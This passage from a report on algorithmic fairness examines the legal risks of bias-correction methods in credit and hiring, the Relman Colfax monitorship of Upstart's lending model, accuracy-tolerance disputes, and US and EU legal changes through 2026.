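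| Data collection | To find groups with poor data | Sometimes, to choose which records to buy | Only if the firm offers checks or trial loans by group |
| Algorithm modification | To compare finished models | For most weights, constraints, penalties and adversaries | Only for group-specific models |
| Post-processing | To choose thresholds or target shares | No | Usually, as with group thresholds and re-ranking |

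The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) covers every aspect of a credit transaction, so even data collection can be legally risky. In the running example, the lender offered rent checks only to declined applicants in group B. A declined applicant in group A could call that disparate treatment. The lender could instead offer the checks to everyone with a short credit history, which would still reach many people in group B.

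The law is less clear when a firm uses group membership only in training. A critic could argue that the firm chose the weights because of race, and the firm could reply that the finished model applies the same formula to everyone. Changing the label or comparing finished models is easier to defend, because the firm then uses group data to evaluate its options but not to train the model. Black and colleagues see this as a practical advantage of looking for the source of bias throughout a project.

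Employment law is stricter about changing scores. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting the scores of employment tests, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done better. The Court held that the city needed strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer is therefore safer correcting a model before it scores real candidates than throwing out the results afterwards.

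In advertising, a firm can reduce the risk by adjusting delivery without giving the system each user's race or sex, as Meta does for housing advertisements. But Meta's system resulted from a settlement with the government, and a settlement does not establish that other companies may lawfully copy the system.

### Can a lender use group thresholds?

The best argument for separate thresholds for different groups is that a single threshold can treat people unequally when the same score means different things in each group, as it did for the late payers in the earlier example. Deborah Hellman argued in 2020 that the law does not forbid every use of race in an algorithm, and that a firm may sometimes use race to decide which other traits to rely on.

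This argument supports correcting inaccurate scores, but it does not support the threshold that the lender used to equalize true positive rates. Under that threshold, the lender approves people in group B who have about a 60% chance of repaying and refuses people in group A who have the same chance. A refused applicant in group A could cite the threshold as evidence of disparate treatment.

Another argument is that lenders should be able to make up for past exclusion. ECOA exempts *special purpose credit programs*, which serve people who would otherwise be refused credit or get worse terms. These programs could limit eligibility by race or sex if the lender followed a written plan. They were legally safer than a hidden adjustment to the scores, but a federal rule restricted them in 2026.

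Some adjustments fall between a group-specific threshold and a race-neutral variable. The lending platform Upstart used the average income of a college's graduates to help predict repayment, which could disadvantage people who had attended minority-serving colleges. It therefore compared each minority-serving college with the average for such colleges. Suppose graduates of minority-serving colleges earn $40,000 on average and other graduates earn $50,000. A minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 is 10% above its group's average, so the model treats it like a college outside the group whose graduates earn $55,000. The adjustment depends on the racial makeup of the college, not the applicant's race. In its second report (2021), Relman Colfax described the adjustment but did not test its effect on lending or judge whether it was legal.

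In the United States, a lender should assume that it cannot set thresholds by race or sex unless its lawyers identify a specific exemption. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, however, as long as being 62 or over does not count against an applicant.

### The Upstart review

Upstart's model underwent an unusually detailed public test for disparate impact. In 2020, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund raised concerns about the model's use of educational data. The two organizations and Upstart appointed Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, as an independent monitor, and the firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

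Relman Colfax set aside many common fairness methods because most proposals did not fit the three-step legal test and some created new legal risks, for example by using separate models for different groups. Black and colleagues overstate this when they write that the monitor dismissed all such methods out of hand. The monitor's first report cites adversarial training among newer ways to find less discriminatory models. When Upstart later adopted a version of that method, Relman Colfax recommended using it more widely if it proved effective.

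The monitor first had to estimate each person's race, because lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not record it. It calculated probabilities from surnames and addresses. Someone with a 50% probability of being Black and a 50% probability of being white counted as half a person in each group.

It then compared approval rates without adjusting for credit history or income. Adjusting for these variables would have treated them as justified, and the test was partly meant to examine whether they were. A ratio of selection rates below 0.90 triggered a search for alternatives. The ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90 in every period the monitor examined, from early 2021 to early 2022. Relman Colfax stressed that this did not by itself establish a violation.

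The search worked as follows:

1. Choose a subset of the variables in Upstart's model.
2. Tune the model's settings for that subset and retrain it.
3. Measure its accuracy and the disparities in its predictions.
4. Feed the predictions of promising models into Upstart's pricing and approval software to see how loan decisions would change.

Even 30 variables have more than a billion possible subsets, so the monitor used optimization software to choose which ones to try. The search used group membership to compare models, but no model used it to score an applicant.

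An alternative also could not create a serious disparity for another group. In the monitor's hypothetical example, an alternative raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 and lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A ban on any deterioration would rule it out, but the monitor would allow it because the ratio for women stays well above the 0.90 threshold.

Relman Colfax's third report (2022) focuses on two alternatives, both of which would have raised approval rates for Black applicants. It measures accuracy with an undisclosed error score that covers both default and early repayment.

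| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error score | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loans that applicants accept | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Model 4 would have brought the ratio to at least 0.90 for every group tested, but the monitor considered its loss of accuracy too large. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, which predicted default about as well as the existing model. The profit estimates are uncertain because they assume that the existing model's predictions are correct, and the monitor found that this model overpredicted default. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was finished, so the monitor could recommend only that Upstart repeat the search on later versions.

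Black and colleagues blame the delay on searching blindly at a single stage, and suggest that better tools for locating bias might have led to an alternative sooner, though they did not test this on Upstart's data. Relman Colfax gives another reason in its final report (2024): the safeguards for Upstart's confidential information made testing much more laborious than an internal review.

### How much accuracy a firm must give up

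Upstart adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, but the two could not agree on when an alternative model was accurate enough. Suppose, for example, that the current model has error scores of 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 on five test sets, and an alternative scores 5 points worse on each. The current model's average is 120, with a standard error of about 7 points. The monitor would accept the alternative because its average, 125, is within the current model's plausible range. Upstart would compare the models on each test set and reject the alternative because it does worse every time.

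Upstart's comparison is the better way to determine which model is more accurate, but with enough data it can detect differences too small to affect the business. Relman Colfax warned that a firm insisting on equal accuracy will rarely, if ever, adopt a less discriminatory model, no matter how elaborate its tests are.

The monitor's standard has the opposite weakness, because a firm that measures accuracy less precisely gets a wider range and so has to accept a larger loss. In Upstart's case, the range was 10 points either side with five test sets. With fifteen, it would have been about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have qualified.

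The monitor supported its position with an experiment on older loans. An alternative model was 8.9 points worse than a comparison model on loans from the same period as the training data, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. This suggests that a measured loss of accuracy may not last. But the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to remove, so the test was not fully independent. Upstart also argued that it depends on investors who are very sensitive to accuracy, and that a tolerance suitable for a bank might not work for its business.

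A firm could avoid some of this dispute by deciding before the search how much profit it will give up, using its past decisions as a guide. Upstart, for example, normally replaced its model only if the new one improved the error score by at least 1 point, so it did not consider smaller gains worth an update. Accepting a loss of up to 1 point would make some alternatives viable but still exclude Model 2.

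### The law in December 2026

An executive order in April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directs federal agencies but cannot repeal a statute, so its effect differs between markets.

The largest change is in consumer lending. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), provides that the Act does not authorize disparate-impact claims. The previous regulation had recognized these claims since the 1970s, based on congressional committee reports. The CFPB argues that the statute itself does not mention discriminatory effects. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

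The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) and three other organizations are suing to overturn it. One of them is BLDS, a consultancy whose statistician worked on the Upstart review. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are scheduled to continue until January 12, 2027. A lender choosing a model in December 2026 therefore has to plan for either outcome.

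The same rule makes it harder for lenders to help a group openly. According to the law firm Steptoe, it prohibits or restricts special purpose credit programs that select customers by characteristics such as race, sex or religion. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), a critical analysis by a consumer-law organization, concludes that the rule practically eliminates these programs at for-profit lenders. Advertising rules became looser, however, because encouraging one group to apply does not count under the rule as unlawfully discouraging people outside the intended audience.

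Mortgage lenders, landlords and companies that deliver housing advertisements still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, since the Supreme Court upheld such claims in 2015. Employers face them under Title VII, whose text has included disparate impact since 1991. The federal government is withdrawing its hiring guidelines on the subject, but applicants can still sue.

States can also act independently. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million over allegations that included disparate impact from its underwriting model. One disputed variable was the average default rate at an applicant's college, which resembles the educational data at issue in the Upstart review. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in decisions such as hiring and promotion if it has a discriminatory effect. A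 national firm that stopped testing for disparate impact because of the federal rule could still be liable under state law.

European firms face a different obstacle, because EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, religion and health, a category that excludes sex and age. Article 10(5) of the EU AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for credit scoring and recruitment, process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not pass it to others, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

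The Act originally scheduled most obligations for high-risk systems to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those for credit scoring and recruitment until as late as December 2027. It also proposed extending the permission to other AI systems and to firms that use systems they did not develop. A firm should check the current text of the Act before relying on either change. The permission concerns data processing, so it does not make it lawful to set different thresholds for different ethnic groups.

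### When the firm buys the model

A firm that buys a model usually cannot change the label, the training data or the algorithm. Banks that lend through Upstart, for example, share one model. Upstart (2020) said in its application to the CFPB that every loan made through the platform helps train the model. A single bank therefore cannot reweight the records or add a constraint for its own applicants.

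The bank still sets minimum requirements for applicants and the highest interest rate it will charge. Upstart's software calculates a rate for each applicant and refuses those whose rate exceeds every eligible bank's limit. Suppose the model sets a rate above 25% for 20 of 100 applicants in group A and 40 of 100 in group B. A bank with a limit of 25% would approve 80 applicants from group A and 60 from group B, so group B's approval rate would be 0.75 times group A's. A bank with a limit high enough to include everyone would approve both groups at the same rate, but more people in group B than in group A would pay rates above 25%. The higher limit moves the disparity from approvals to prices, so a bank has to measure both.

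A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract. Darden School of Business' *Upstart's Upshot* (2023) is a case study in which Alliant Credit Union must decide whether to partner with Upstart. A buyer in that position could require the model's results on its own past applicants, broken down by group, as well as access to raw scores, notice of model updates and a right to independent testing. It could also check that the model's label matches the buyer's goal, which was not true of the health algorithm.

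### Who can act and who can check

Inside a firm, the people who find a disparity often lack the authority to correct its cause. For a firm like the example lender, the division might look like this:

| Intervention | Who has to agree | Likely time | What an outside auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | The executive responsible for the business goal | Days if a better label is on file, months if not | The label and an independent measure of the goal |
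| Data collection | Whoever controls the budget, privacy lawyers and the people who supply the data | Days for a rent check, two years for loan outcomes | Records of whom the firm approached and who refused |
| Algorithm modification | Data scientists and the staff who approve models, or the vendor | Days to train, often months to validate and install | Training data and code, or secure access to the model |
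| Post-processing | The manager responsible for the decision rule, with legal approval | Hours to change, longer to approve | Scores, final decisions and group membership |

Post-processing is the quickest to install and the easiest to check, but it carries the greatest legal risk when it uses group membership. Changing the label carries less legal risk, but a data scientist can rarely do it alone, because it may change what the business counts as success.

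In 2019, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine-learning products and surveyed another 267. Most interviewees said their teams considered data collection, not the algorithm, the most important place to intervene. Interviews can show what practitioners prioritize and what obstacles they face, but not whether their chosen remedies worked.

Public code shows a different pattern. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that used any of 13 fairness software libraries. Some were only for learning. Among those that used the libraries to correct bias in practical tasks, methods that change training were the most common, while 37.9% used pre-processing and 17.2% used post-processing. This is weak evidence of what firms do, because the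 percentages would fit 11 and 5 projects out of just 29, and companies keep most of their code private. The count would also mostly miss projects that chose a better label or collected new records, because the libraries adjust existing data, models and predictions.

Das and colleagues also analysed 4,212 issue reports and comments about the libraries. Developers struggled to decide what fairness meant in their own project and how to check a remedy's results. So a firm with the software may still need a lawyer and someone who knows the business to help it choose a setting.

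Outside auditors may also be unable to publish all their results. The public versions of the Upstart reports omit the exact approval ratios and the model's average error score to protect commercial information. Readers can follow the monitor's method but cannot calculate how much Model 2 would have narrowed the gap for Black applicants. Relman Colfax and the parties recommended giving researchers secure access to lenders' data and requiring public reporting for more types of loan, as American law already does for mortgages.
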